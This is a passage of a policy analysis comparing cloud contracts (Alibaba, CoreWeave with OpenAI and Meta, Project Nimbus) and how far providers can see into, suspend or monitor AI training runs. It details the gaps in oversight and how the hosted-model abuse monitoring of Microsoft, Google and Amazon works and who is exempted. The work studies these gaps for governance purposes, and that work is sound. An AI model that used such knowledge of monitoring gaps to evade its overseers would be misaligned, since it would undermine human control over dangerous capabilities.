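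The Lingjun terms require a tenant to keep access logs for "your own website" (自己网站), including what it published, when, and the internet addresses and domain names involved, and to provide them when state bodies lawfully ask. This duty fits a training cluster poorly. A developer in the third month of a training run may have published nothing, and its most interesting records, such as those showing what data it used and what the half-trained model can do, are not website logs. The clause closely matches one in Alibaba Cloud's *Product Service Agreement* (2018), the general contract that these terms supplement. Alibaba probably copied it without thinking much about training.

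Under another clause, the service is in principle "only for your own use" (只限您自用). If Alibaba lets a tenant buy capacity for someone else, the tenant must make that party follow the contract and is jointly liable for everything that party does, even if Alibaba knows who was actually responsible. In chains of providers, this gives Alibaba a party to hold liable and gives the tenant a reason to find out what its own customers are doing.

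Alibaba's general contract comes closer to the rules on data. It makes tenants responsible for the source and content of their data, presumably including training data, and for the consequences if the content violates "laws, regulations, departmental rules, or national policies". But Alibaba only advises tenants to assess whether their data is lawful, and doesn't require them to show that they have done so. The section on its AI platform covers only billing. Tenants must also follow a separate acceptable-use policy and protect state secrets.

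Alibaba must disclose a customer's data when state authorities lawfully demand it under "relevant laws, regulations, or policy documents". The contract defines this data as anything the customer processes or stores through the service, which seems to include model weights. The authorities could obtain a copy of a model from Alibaba without asking its developer. That could help a government investigate a dangerous model, but it would also let the government acquire one. The clause doesn't require Alibaba to report anything on its own initiative.

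Alibaba can suspend a tenant for breaking the contract or because it "determines that your usage is abnormal", and it has sole discretion over how to respond. After a material breach, such as a serious violation of the law, it may end the service early and delete all the tenant's data, including any checkpoints.

A tenant that only rents chips therefore has a general duty to obey the law and a few specific duties written for websites. Neither contract gives the tenant specific duties based on the state's rules on generative AI.

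### Hosted models

Alibaba's contracts follow the state's rules much more closely when Alibaba itself runs the model, as it does in its hosted service, Model Studio. Under Alibaba Cloud's *Model Studio service-specific terms*, customers who try out a model may not remove or alter the "AI-generated" labels the service adds, and they must avoid entering anything that may violate the law or "public order and good morals". A company that uses the team version of one subscription must have its identity authenticated.

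Alibaba also uses software to enforce the promise about content, so the rule against prohibited content applies even to users who have never read the terms. Qwen's *千问算法及模型备案信息说明*, a notice about the algorithm and model filings for Alibaba's own chatbot, says that a filter first checks what the user has entered. If the input fails, the model generates nothing and the user receives a standard safe reply. If it passes, the model produces an answer, which goes through another filter before the user sees it.

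The same approach would be difficult on rented chips. A filter can block a question about a forbidden subject, but there is nothing similar to block when a tenant's own program adjusts the billions of numbers in a model.

### From the filing rule to the tenant

Suppose a start-up in Guangzhou rents a Lingjun cluster to train a chatbot. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Platform For AI* (2026), the customer first fills in a form about the cluster it needs and confirms that the machines are available, then places the order through a purchase link that Alibaba sends. The start-up has no use for a filing number at this stage because it has no model yet. The exemption in Article 2 applies while the start-up is only developing the chatbot, so the company can train for months without filing anything.

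When the start-up prepares to launch, it has to file if the chatbot could influence public opinion. Article 17 of the Measures then requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing, and the start-up also applies to the provincial regulator to file the model. If it had built the chatbot on a hosted model that Alibaba had already filed, it could register instead of filing the model.

The contract repeats this duty only in general terms. Alibaba publishes a fuller version of its general contract, the Alibaba Cloud *Service Agreement*, with the terms for another product. This version requires customers to obtain any "government permits or approvals" that their activities need. Its examples include website filings and licences for games and video. Model filings are not listed, but they probably count, because the list is expressly incomplete and already includes one kind of filing. If the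 start-up launched without filing, Alibaba could suspend it for breaching a clause like this one.

However, Alibaba would first have to find out. The agreement has no step at which a customer must show a model filing number, and the cluster's workload might not change when the product launches. An app store is in a better position, because developers must submit their products there before the public can download them. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao, 2023) reports that on 31 July 2023 the operator of a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered services related to ChatGPT. The operator told developers that it had reviewed their apps and found that they lacked the licences needed to operate in China. The Interim Measures would not take effect for another two weeks, so the operator relied on earlier rules about synthetic media.

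Identity checks apply more directly to the cloud tenant. Alibaba's account records can include identity-card numbers, passport details and business licences. If Alibaba Cloud finds a security problem with an account on its international site, it suspends the order and asks for identity documents, which take one to three working days to process. AWS's standard agreement requires much less identity information. Alibaba is therefore likely to know who is renting a cluster, though not necessarily what they are training on it.

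### Other Chinese clouds and their international terms

ByteDance's cloud, Volcano Engine, updated its standard data agreement, *数据保护协议* (2021), in February 2025. The agreement covers the processing and security of customers' data and takes priority over conflicting data terms in other contracts, unless the parties have a separate special agreement. Volcano Engine's white paper on generative AI security, *生成式AI安全白皮书* (2025), begins its chapter on risks with regulatory compliance, before privacy or the security of the models themselves. The paper is partly marketing, but it gives some idea of what the company expects customers to worry about first.

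DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace software company, offers a managed training service under its *钉钉炼丹炉大模型平台服务协议* (2024), which covers dataset management as well as model training. DingTalk may revise the agreement at any time because of changes in "laws, regulations and policies" (法律法规及政策). The new version replaces the old one on publication, whereas Alibaba Cloud's general contract requires 30 days' notice of changes. A new state rule on training could therefore enter DingTalk's terms in the middle of a customer's training run.

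PPIO, a smaller cloud, rents out servers and sells access to large models. Its *用户协议* (2025) describes the company as "a neutral provider of technical services" (中立的技术服务提供者). That is a fair description of renting out bare machines but much less convincing for hosted models, because a company that offers generative AI to the public through a programming interface has its own duties under the Measures, regardless of how its contract describes it.

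Chinese clouds use separate contracts for customers abroad. Under Qwen Cloud's *Customer Agreement* (2026), Alibaba's international contract for its Qwen service, the customer's location determines which company they contract with. Tencent Cloud's *LLM Service TokenHub Terms of Service* (2026), which cover hosted models, also assign customers to a Tencent company by region. Alibaba also keeps the accounts separate, and a customer with an international account cannot activate the Chinese version of Model Studio.

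Under Tencent Cloud's international *AI Service Terms* (2026), customers accept the "inherent and unavoidable risks" of generative AI and bear full responsibility for all consequences of their use. The terms apply even to AI software that Tencent licenses for private deployment. Huawei Cloud offers its Pangu models on a platform where customers can also develop large models. In its *Legal Clauses*, Huawei Cloud promises to process what customers enter only as they have authorised, except where the service needs it or "laws and regulations" require otherwise. The clause doesn't specify which country's laws.

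The Measures apply to services offered to the public in China, wherever the computers are. A model trained in Singapore would come under them if its developer offered it to people in Shanghai, while a model trained in Hangzhou would be exempt if it were offered only to people abroad. The choice between a domestic and an international cloud contract therefore doesn't determine whether a developer has to file its model. Chinese developers do use computers in other countries, although new American rules restrict their access to advanced chips there.

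### Dangerous training

Content rules and filing duties reach developers of public-facing services in China fairly well, but they have much less effect on a developer whose model is dangerous before launch.

If a laboratory rented a Lingjun cluster to train a model for designing viruses and kept the model for its own staff, the Interim Measures wouldn't apply, because it would be offering nothing to the public. Its training data might consist entirely of lawfully obtained scientific papers. Alibaba's contract would still require the laboratory to obey other Chinese laws, including those on biosecurity, but training the model might not break any of them. A developer would be much more likely to get into trouble for a chatbot that insulted the nation's leaders.

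Alibaba's fuller agreement has a clause that might help. It prohibits customers from uploading, storing or publishing content that "harms social order, public safety, or public morality". Model weights are arguably content, as they are in several Western contracts, and a virus-design model could harm public safety. But the clause, like CoreWeave's similar one, was probably written with websites in mind. Alibaba would also struggle to discover a violation. Under the same agreement, it monitors how customers use its services and looks for signs of unsafe data, but this monitoring excludes the data customers process and store.

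Alibaba's terms for Lingjun treat "the very fact" (事实本身) that a customer has bought the service as confidential, along with the equipment and its configuration. A customer that revealed the purchase could owe Alibaba compensation for lost business and damage to its reputation. The terms allow some disclosures, such as those required by a court or government department, but a researcher or journalist asking which developers were training on Lingjun would get little help from Alibaba or its customers.

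Despite the exemption for private development, most large Chinese training runs probably lead to a product that someone has to file, because companies usually train expensive models to sell access to them. The regulator can then examine the model before the public uses it, a check that the standard terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not provide. But filing comes after training, and by then someone could already have stolen the weights or used them inside the company. The assessment may also focus on the wrong dangers, since a model can refuse every politically sensitive question and still be very good at finding security holes.

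These contracts could easily carry stricter rules. If China required developers to report large training runs or test models for dangerous abilities during training, tenants would have to comply under the clauses on obeying the law, and clouds could cut them off if they didn't. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Those standards ought to cover training. But the clouds would only repeat them in their terms unless the law also required checks during training, perhaps starting with the form a tenant fills in to order a cluster.

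## Negotiated contracts compared with click-through terms

A developer that rents billions of dollars' worth of chips can negotiate a contract that removes most of the provider's usual powers. These contracts are normally secret, but publicly traded US companies have to file their most important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and CoreWeave has filed agreements it made with OpenAI and Meta.

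### What CoreWeave promised OpenAI

In March 2025, CoreWeave announced its first deal with OpenAI, worth up to $11.9 billion, under which OpenAI also agreed to invest $350 million in CoreWeave's stock (CoreWeave, 2025). Further deals in May and September raised the total to about $22.4 billion. CoreWeave (2025) announced that the September deal would power the training of OpenAI's "most advanced next-generation models", so the machines supplied under it may host some of the largest training runs in the world.

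CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI sets the general rules for renting bare machines, while separate order forms specify the machines and prices. Sam Altman signed the agreement for OpenAI on 7 May 2025, and CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, signed the next day.

OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave requires it to obey the law and follow CoreWeave's AUP "in the form attached" to the contract. Unlike ordinary customers, OpenAI is therefore not bound by new versions that CoreWeave posts on its website. OpenAI's basic duties otherwise look much like other customers', but there are big differences in what CoreWeave may do if OpenAI violates them.

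Under section 2(d), CoreWeave may not suspend OpenAI's access "at any time for any reason", with a few listed exceptions. It may suspend access to comply with a law enforcement order, subpoena or injunction that expressly requires suspension, or with a legally binding demand from a regulator that oversees CoreWeave. It may also do so for outages that both companies have agreed on and for events beyond its control, such as wars and pandemics. Other clauses allow suspension for unpaid bills or at OpenAI's request. Even a serious violation of the acceptable-use policy is not a listed exception.

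Even when the authorities order a suspension, CoreWeave must tell OpenAI immediately if the law allows, share what it knows, and restore the service as soon as it can. If OpenAI wants to challenge a law enforcement order, CoreWeave must cooperate with OpenAI's reasonable requests.

Section 3(a) requires OpenAI to follow the AUP and several other documents, but it omits the AUP from its list of documents whose material violation counts as a material breach of the contract. This matters because an uncorrected material breach is one of the two main grounds for termination, along with insolvency.

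Section 9(c) also prevents CoreWeave from terminating on the ground that a serious enough AUP violation is a material breach. If OpenAI uses the machines unlawfully or violates the AUP, CoreWeave's "sole remedy" is an indemnity, a promise by OpenAI to pay CoreWeave's losses from certain claims. CoreWeave "shall not have the right to terminate" the agreement or an order form for such use. Large customers fairly often negotiate a softer AUP, but CoreWeave has also agreed to keep serving OpenAI even if OpenAI uses its machines to break the law.

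Section 9(c) preserves the right to terminate on other grounds. If OpenAI stopped paying its bills or refused to pay an indemnity it owed, CoreWeave could presumably treat that as a separate breach. CoreWeave would first have to give OpenAI time to correct the breach, and after termination it would normally have to keep the machines running through a transition period.

### What CoreWeave may look at

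Section 4(a) bars CoreWeave from accessing, intercepting, using or sharing OpenAI's data except as necessary to comply with the law or an official demand, and then only after giving OpenAI written notice. The contract defines this data to include files that OpenAI creates or stores on the machines, so the restriction covers model weights as well as training data.

Providers often accept no obligation to check customers' data for material that is subject to special legal requirements. Section 4(d) of OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave goes further, giving CoreWeave "no obligation (or right)" to do so. CoreWeave may collect performance statistics, such as error rates and capacity use, but these must not be detailed enough to reveal OpenAI's data.

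CoreWeave's standard AUP requires prior written consent for security research, but Section 4(b) of the agreement refers to OpenAI's "right" to conduct security testing, which it defines to include security or malware research using CoreWeave's systems. OpenAI has to take precautions and give CoreWeave the results of any vulnerability tests. By comparison, NVIDIA's standard cloud terms let NVIDIA order a customer to stop testing. OpenAI apparently needs no one's permission to test whether a new model writes malware, which is good for safety, but it may also need no permission to train a model to write malware.

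### What the filing leaves out

Before filing the contract, CoreWeave removed the passages it considered immaterial and confidential, including the caps on liability, the time allowed for correcting a breach, and the list of claims that OpenAI's indemnity covers. Part of that list can be inferred from section 8, which refers to one item on infringement and another on unlawful use and AUP violations.

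The attached AUP, Exhibit B, appears only as a title, so it could be the public policy or a version that OpenAI's lawyers rewrote. This is a serious gap because the exhibits take priority over the main agreement when the two conflict. If Exhibit B kept the public policy's rule on security research, OpenAI might need consent after all.

The public AUP also lets CoreWeave suspend customers for any violation. If Exhibit B contains the same power, it contradicts section 2(d), and CoreWeave could argue that the exhibit takes precedence. But OpenAI would have a good counterargument, because the limit on remedies in section 9(c) applies "notwithstanding anything set forth in this Agreement to the contrary", and the agreement includes its exhibits. The order forms take precedence over everything else and are confidential. They could contain safety conditions or remove some of CoreWeave's few remaining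 powers.

### Meta's agreement

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta has signatures dated 8 and 10 December 2023, about 17 months before OpenAI's agreement. It is much closer to a standard contract than OpenAI's is.

The AUP in Meta's contract is the one on CoreWeave's website, with a current copy attached. The contract doesn't say clearly whether later versions bind Meta, but defining the policy by its web address suggests that they do. Under section 3(a), any use that violates the AUP is a breach. CoreWeave may terminate if the breach is material and Meta doesn't correct it within a number of days that CoreWeave has redacted. Meta's contract has no clause like section 9(c) of OpenAI's contract to prevent CoreWeave from terminating.

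Section 2(d) lets CoreWeave suspend Meta in its "sole discretion" for emergency maintenance, to protect the security or integrity of its own systems and those of its suppliers, or when the authorities require it. If a model Meta was training started attacking CoreWeave's network, CoreWeave could cut it off at once, but the clause would not help if the model could only attack other people's networks.

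However, CoreWeave did not promise Meta that these would be the only grounds for suspension. The AUP separately allows CoreWeave to suspend customers, and nothing in the main agreement clearly contradicts it. CoreWeave can therefore probably suspend Meta for an AUP violation too, although Meta would no doubt dispute such a suspension.

If CoreWeave ends the contract because of Meta's breach, Meta also owes the fees for the rest of every order, minus whatever CoreWeave earns by selling the machines or renting them to someone else. Under the standard terms, a small customer whose order CoreWeave cancels gets a partial refund. In this respect, CoreWeave has less to lose by enforcing its rules against Meta than against a start-up.

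CoreWeave may access Meta's data only as necessary to provide the service or comply with the law, but another clause lets it access information to investigate credible security risks to its network and deal with fraud. CoreWeave has no obligation to check Meta's data for legal problems, though the clause on this does not include the words "or right" after "obligation".

### What a start-up gets

CoreWeave's click-through terms favor the company far more than its negotiated contracts with Meta and OpenAI do. Under the click-through terms, CoreWeave may "access, read, preserve, and disclose any information" that it reasonably believes is necessary to enforce the terms, including by investigating possible violations. It may do the same to protect public safety, a ground that neither negotiated contract contains.

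If CoreWeave suspended a start-up by mistake, the start-up could recover at most what it had paid in the previous 12 months. A customer of three weeks might get back only three weeks' fees, even if the suspension let a competitor release a product first. The start-up, however, has to cover any losses CoreWeave suffers from the start-up's use of the service, its data or its breach of the terms, with no stated cap.

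| CoreWeave's power | Start-up (click-through, 2022) | Meta (December 2023) | OpenAI (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the rules | By posting new terms, without notice | Probably by posting a new AUP, but not by rewriting the main agreement | AUP fixed in the form attached |
| Inspect data | To investigate violations or protect the public, among other reasons | To provide the service, comply with the law, or deal with fraud and security problems | Only to comply with the law or an official demand, with written notice |
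| Suspend | Immediately, for any violation of the AUP | For emergencies, security, official demands or unpaid bills, and probably for AUP violations | For official orders, agreed outages, events beyond its control or unpaid bills, or at OpenAI's request |
| Terminate | May cancel an order at the end of the month after a material violation | After an uncorrected material breach, which can include an AUP violation | After an uncorrected material breach, but not for unlawful use or AUP violations |
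| Recover money | All losses from the customer's use, data or breach, with no stated cap | Losses from certain outside claims, outside the general cap, plus remaining fees after termination | Losses from outside claims over unlawful use or AUP violations, with no cap |

Suppose a former employee gives CoreWeave convincing evidence that a developer is using its machines to train a model to break into hospital networks. If the developer is a start-up, CoreWeave can suspend it the same day and read its files to check the allegation. If the developer is Meta, CoreWeave can give notice of a breach and demand that Meta stop, and can probably suspend Meta under the AUP in the meantime.

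If the developer is OpenAI, CoreWeave can't open the files, suspend the service or terminate the contract. It can ask OpenAI to stop, which may well work because the two companies depend on each other so much. It can also go to the police, but a voluntary report might breach confidentiality, since the contract's exceptions mainly cover disclosures that the law or the authorities require. A court would probably be reluctant to punish CoreWeave for reporting a serious crime, but its lawyers might still hesitate. CoreWeave could suspend the service if the police then obtained an order that expressly required it.

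### Reasons to give up these powers

CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI is defensible. Roberts objected that Amazon had decided on its own to remove WikiLeaks. The OpenAI agreement leaves such decisions to courts, police and regulators, who answer to the public in ways that CoreWeave does not.

This argument works well for ordinary crimes but badly for dangerous training that is legal, because the authorities may have no power to order a suspension. The clause on regulators is also narrow. It would not cover an agency that supervised AI developers but had no authority over CoreWeave, so the agency would have to give its orders to OpenAI or get an injunction.

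OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want protection. CoreWeave's public AUP includes bans on harming others and connecting to hosts without permission, which are so broad that a large developer could easily be violating some part of the policy. CoreWeave could use a minor violation as leverage in a price dispute. The threat would be serious because a developer that has reserved billions of dollars' worth of chips can't quickly move to another provider.

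Lenders probably like the arrangement too, because a lender who expects OpenAI's payments to repay a loan would not want CoreWeave to stop those payments over an acceptable-use dispute. CoreWeave borrows heavily to buy machines, and the contract lets it tell lenders about its business with OpenAI. Boardroom Alpha reproduces loan terms that refer to an earlier master agreement between the two companies, dated 7 March 2025.

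These reasons justify protecting OpenAI from arbitrary suspension, but they don't require a complete ban on suspension and termination for misuse. The companies could have allowed suspension for a few very serious violations, perhaps after an independent expert had confirmed them. Even Meta's simpler arrangement, which requires CoreWeave to give notice and wait before terminating, prevents CoreWeave from ending the contract over a trivial violation.

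### What the indemnity is worth

CoreWeave did keep one remedy, an indemnity from OpenAI for unlawful use and AUP violations. The contract generally caps both companies' liability, but section 8 exempts this indemnity from the cap. The usual exclusion of lost revenue and other indirect losses doesn't apply to it either, so in principle OpenAI could owe CoreWeave more than the whole contract is worth.

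Unlimited liability deters a company that has the money to pay. In theory, a start-up's indemnity covers more than OpenAI's, but a start-up with $2 million in the bank can't pay a $50 million judgment. OpenAI's indemnity is worth more to CoreWeave, and OpenAI has more to lose by breaking the rules.

But the indemnity applies only when a third party brings a claim against CoreWeave. In the hospital example, CoreWeave would have nothing to claim while the model was in training, because nobody would have been hurt yet. If criminals later used the model, the hospitals would probably sue OpenAI directly, and OpenAI would face those claims with or without the indemnity. The indemnity adds to OpenAI's incentives only to the extent that the hospitals could also win money from CoreWeave.

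The indemnity is an even weaker deterrent against a catastrophe. A disaster that killed a million people would cause losses far beyond what any AI developer could pay, and a company can't lose more than it has. Suspending service can prevent harm, whereas an indemnity only determines who pays for it afterwards. The indemnity also gives CoreWeave less reason to worry about what OpenAI does, since OpenAI would normally pay if someone sued CoreWeave.

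### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon have reportedly made a similar promise to the Israeli government under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract agreed in 2021 to provide the state with cloud computing and AI services. +972 Magazine, Local Call and *The Guardian* published an investigation of the contract in October 2025. The investigation, which appears in The Wire's *No Restrictions and a Secret Wink*, relied on sources familiar with the negotiations and on leaked documents from Israel's Finance Ministry, including a finalised version of the contract.

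Under the Project Nimbus contract, Google and Amazon reportedly may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaches their terms of service. They cannot suspend or withdraw access for customers, including security services and military units, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google, Amazon agreed to stringent unorthodox controls in Project Nimbus contract*. Misbar's *‘Wink Mechanism’* (2025) explains that the ban on restrictions applies even if the companies later change their policies, and that breaking it would lead to legal action.

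The investigation also reported that if a foreign court orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data, the company must secretly alert Israel through signals hidden in payments. CoreWeave must also notify OpenAI of official demands for OpenAI's data, but in writing. Its contract requires notice of a suspension only where the law allows it.

Both companies have denied evading any legal obligations. That denial is mainly relevant to the warning system, since a provider that agrees not to enforce its own terms isn't necessarily breaking any law. Google addressed its terms more directly in a 2024 statement to The Intercept, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel’s leading arms makers required to use Google, Amazon cloud services*. A spokesperson said that the Israeli ministries using Nimbus "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy", and that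 the work was not directed at military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. Amazon declined to comment for that article.

Google's statement and the leak could both be accurate. The ministries may have agreed to follow Google's AUP while Google agreed not to cut them off for violating it. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave combines the same two promises. Democracy Now!'s headline *Google and Amazon Violated Their Own Terms of Service* (2025) is slightly misleading. Google's standard terms allow a negotiated contract to replace them, so exempting Israel wouldn't in itself violate them.

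The digital-rights group EFF wrote in April 2026 that neither Amazon nor Google had taken meaningful action over Nimbus since EFF first raised its concerns in late 2024. It said Amazon had ignored its letters and Google had repeatedly promised a reply. The contract may have prevented the companies from acting, or they may not have wanted to. Microsoft, which was not a party to Nimbus, blocked some of the Israeli military's access to its products in 2025.

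Nimbus is weaker evidence about AI training than CoreWeave's filings. The press reports mostly paraphrase the clause, whose exact wording could matter a great deal, and nothing in them suggests that Israel was training large models under the contract. But the case suggests that even the biggest providers will give up the power to enforce their AUPs to win certain customers. They reportedly did so for a contract worth about a twentieth as much as OpenAI's deals with CoreWeave.

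### Do the largest training runs face the weakest terms?

Large AI developers may negotiate looser acceptable-use terms than the click-through terms start-ups accept. A cloud provider can replace a start-up more easily than a customer that brings in billions, so the customers who can train the most powerful models can also demand the most freedom. If this is generally true, cloud terms are strictest for the developers least able to cause a catastrophe.

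CoreWeave's finances fit this argument. At the end of 2024, it had $15.1 billion of contracted work still to deliver. A March 2025 contract with OpenAI added up to $11.55 billion, or about 43% of the new total, before further deals in May and September. Microsoft was CoreWeave's largest customer in both 2023 and 2024. A provider that depends on so few customers cannot easily insist on its standard AUP.

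Meta fits the argument less well, because it was much larger and richer than OpenAI yet accepted stricter terms. One plausible explanation is that AI chips were very scarce in late 2023, which strengthened CoreWeave's position. Meta also has its own data centres, so it may have cared less about any single supplier. Another possibility is that the products differed. OpenAI rented bare machines, while Meta's contract also covers services in which CoreWeave runs more of the software.

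Two contracts from one provider are also a very small sample. BamSEC's *CoreWeave Inc* lists four filings titled "Master Services Agreement" without naming the customers. Two of them have the same full title and length as the OpenAI contract, so they may be the same document filed twice. Law Insider's *Common use of Processed Customer Data Clause in Contracts* shows the words "no obligation (or right)" in two CoreWeave contracts, which may also be duplicates. Law Insider has another CoreWeave contract, with an unnamed customer, that lets CoreWeave access data as necessary to provide the service (Law Insider). On that point it is closer to Meta's contract than to OpenAI's.

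Other important contracts are not public. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to a multibillion-dollar deal with CoreWeave to help build and run its Claude models, but the companies did not disclose the precise financial terms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026). Large customers' agreements with Amazon, Microsoft and Google might be stricter, since those providers depend less on any one AI developer, or Nimbus might be typical of what they concede. Being a large customer does not guarantee security, since SpaceX can end its agreements to supply Anthropic with computing power on 90 days' notice, according to its filing, quoted by Willison (2026).

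The OpenAI contract shows that a provider can waive nearly all its power over a frontier developer, but it is too early to call this the rule. The waiver may also change little in practice, because CoreWeave would be very reluctant to suspend a customer that supplied two-fifths of its future revenue, whatever the contract allowed. The waiver would matter in an emergency so obvious that losing the revenue no longer seemed important. CoreWeave could then still switch off Meta's machines fairly quickly, but to switch off OpenAI's it would have to break its contract or wait for an official order.

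## Who answers for a training run, and what the provider can see of it

CoreWeave promised OpenAI not to look at its data, but even a provider that has made no such promise usually sees little of a training run. Cloud companies have long divided security work with their tenants, leaving the inside of a rented machine to the tenant.

### The shared-responsibility model

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* distinguishes security "of" the cloud, which is Amazon's job, from security "in" the cloud, which is the tenant's. AWS protects the buildings, the hardware, the network and the virtualisation layer, the software that splits one physical computer into several virtual ones. A tenant that rents an EC2 machine has to update the machine's operating system, maintain any software it installs and configure the firewall. AWS is therefore responsible if a thief steals a disk from the data centre, while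 the tenant is responsible if it chooses a weak password and someone logs in and copies its model weights.

The tenant has fewer responsibilities when AWS does more of the work. With Amazon's storage service, for example, AWS also runs the operating system, and the tenant mainly decides how to encrypt its data and who may open it. AWS and the tenant share some duties, such as fixing known security flaws, but each is responsible only for its own layer.

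This arrangement protects the tenant's work from outsiders, but it does not require either side to prevent that work from harming other people. The contract leaves that to the AUP.

### Versions for AI

Several companies and industry groups have extended the shared responsibility model to AI. Microsoft divides an AI system into the platform that runs the AI model, the application built on that platform, and the way people use the application. When a customer builds its own model on rented Azure machines, Microsoft provides the infrastructure and the customer manages the security of its models, data and applications. Oracle's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI* similarly makes the provider of rented compute responsible for the physical security of the chips, the virtualisation layer and the fast network between machines.

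AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts customers into five groups by how much of the model they control, from a company whose employees use a public chatbot to one that trains a model from scratch. AWS tells the last group, "You own every aspect of the model," and advises them to have their lawyers write terms of service for any outsiders who use it. A developer training a model from scratch on EC2 therefore has to obey Amazon's use policy and is expected to write its own.

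Google has contributed partly through the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. Adkins and Venables (2024) announced in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* that the group would draw on Google's Secure AI Framework. The Cloud Security Alliance, another industry body, has a version that covers data protection, model security and vulnerability management, with tables showing who does what.

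The most detailed version is CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which adds layers for regulated industries and for companies that develop models. Its main principle is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. The summary matrix doesn't fully follow this principle, because it labels every layer of rented infrastructure both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". The appendix is clearer, stating that customers on rented infrastructure have "complete responsibility for model safety and security" and must supply all the safeguards and monitoring.

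The table combines the duties that AWS, Microsoft and CoSAI describe. The middle column is partly an inference, because CoSAI has no separate category for managed training and lists models that customers deploy on SageMaker alongside those on EC2.

| Duty | Rented compute | Managed training service | Hosted model service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the buildings, chips and network | Provider | Provider | Provider |
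| Update the operating system | Tenant | Usually the provider | Provider |
| Check the training data | Tenant | Tenant | Model's developer, and the tenant for any data it adds |
| Decide who has access | Tenant | Tenant, with the provider's tools | Tenant, with the provider's tools |
| Filter and monitor use of the model | Tenant | Usually the tenant | Provider and model's developer, with the tenant responsible for its own application |
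| Comply with the rules of the tenant's industry | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant |
| Attack the model to find its weaknesses, and document its abilities | Tenant | Tenant | Model's developer |

### Who tests for dangerous abilities

These frameworks divide responsibility for security, data and legal compliance. None specifically makes anyone responsible for finding out whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape human control.

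CoSAI comes closest with the duties in the last row of the table. It expects a model's developer to document the model's "capabilities and limitations" thoroughly, which ought to include dangerous ones. It also expects red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, but only "against known attack vectors". This tests whether people can attack the model, not whether the model can help them attack someone else, so a model that gives useful advice on making nerve gas could pass.

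CoSAI illustrates the framework with a case in which someone tricks a company's chatbot into revealing customers' personal data. The model's developer answers for how easily the model was fooled, the cloud provider for keeping the damage away from other tenants, the application's developer for the missing safeguards, and the company for letting the chatbot reach the data at all. This is a sensible way to stop four organisations from blaming each other. If a laboratory trains a virus-design model from scratch on rented chips, however, the framework divides responsibility between only two parties. The provider answers for the buildings, chips and network, and the laboratory for everything else, including any test of the model.

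The framework also lists the evidence customers should request from each supplier. They should ask a model's developer for red-team results, and a cloud provider for a security audit, a summary of penetration tests and a commitment on how fast it handles incidents. The list doesn't include information about what the provider's tenants are training. CoSAI leaves the consequences of failure to regulation, contracts and internal policy, but most contracts don't require these tests.

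Cloud companies do test for dangerous abilities when they have a stake in the model. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft assesses its own most advanced models for their ability to help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, to do AI research on their own, and to undermine human control. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS security chief Amy Herzog writes that AWS's red team helped Anthropic strengthen the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 before AWS offered the model again, and that AWS considers its responsibilities to "the Internet and society as a whole" when it releases models. A tenant's model on EC2 could have the same hacking skills as Fable 5, but AWS doesn't release that model, so it has no reason to test it under the shared-responsibility model.

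### How providers monitor hosted models

In a hosted model service, every prompt and answer passes through the provider's systems, and all three big providers use software to look for abuse.

Microsoft starts with classifiers, models that score prompts and answers by the type and severity of any harm. Other software looks for patterns over time, such as frequent harmful requests or repeated attempts to get round the model's safeguards. If it finds one, an AI model may review a sample of the customer's prompts and answers. Microsoft's employees review the material when the automated review is inconclusive or unavailable, and they need a manager's approval to see it. When Microsoft confirms serious enough abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

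Customers with confidential data can apply for modified monitoring only if they have a Microsoft account team or are in an eligible programme. Under this arrangement, Microsoft doesn't store their prompts for human review, although automated checks may continue. Microsoft admits that detection may then be less accurate, and it may set stricter conditions for some advanced models.

Google's classifiers work similarly. As of September 2025, Google Cloud could log a customer's prompts for up to 30 days if a classifier found something suspicious, and authorised employees could then read them. The process covered only Google's own language models. Customers could ask for an exemption through an online form, and Google did not log prompts for customers with invoiced accounts, who tend to be large businesses.

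Amazon's monitoring depends on the model. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps flagged prompts and answers from most OpenAI models for up to 30 days, for automated checks only. With Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may read the flagged ones. Claude Opus 4.8 requires no retention. The Service Terms that ConductAtlas has recorded allow Bedrock to store prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect violations, so for most models AWS keeps less than its contract permits.

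The stricter treatment of Fable comes from Anthropic. When AWS launched Fable 5.1, it explained that Anthropic classes the model as a "Covered Model", with extra rules on retention and safety review wherever a customer uses it. AWS's *Data retention* says that customers must opt in to human review before they can use either version of Fable, and that Bedrock otherwise rejects their requests. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, AWS required customers to let it share their prompts and the model's answers with Anthropic. AWS has since replaced this with review by its own staff, and no longer shares the content with model developers.

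Exemptions from Amazon's monitoring also go mainly to selected customers. Until the end of 2026, customers eligible for a programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can use Fable without having their prompts and answers kept. After that, AWS will keep them, as it does for other customers, though it plans to let eligible customers hold the encryption keys and provide the storage. For Claude models in general, Anthropic decides who qualifies for an exemption.

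Large customers can therefore avoid human review most easily, just as they can most easily negotiate a softer AUP. A provider knows much more about a bank with an account manager than about an unknown customer paying by credit card, so this is less worrying than it sounds. Anthropic's rules for Fable and Microsoft's stricter conditions for some advanced models show that providers can scrutinize models more closely as they become more capable. But on rented compute, a tenant's model can become far more capable without any closer scrutiny from the provider.

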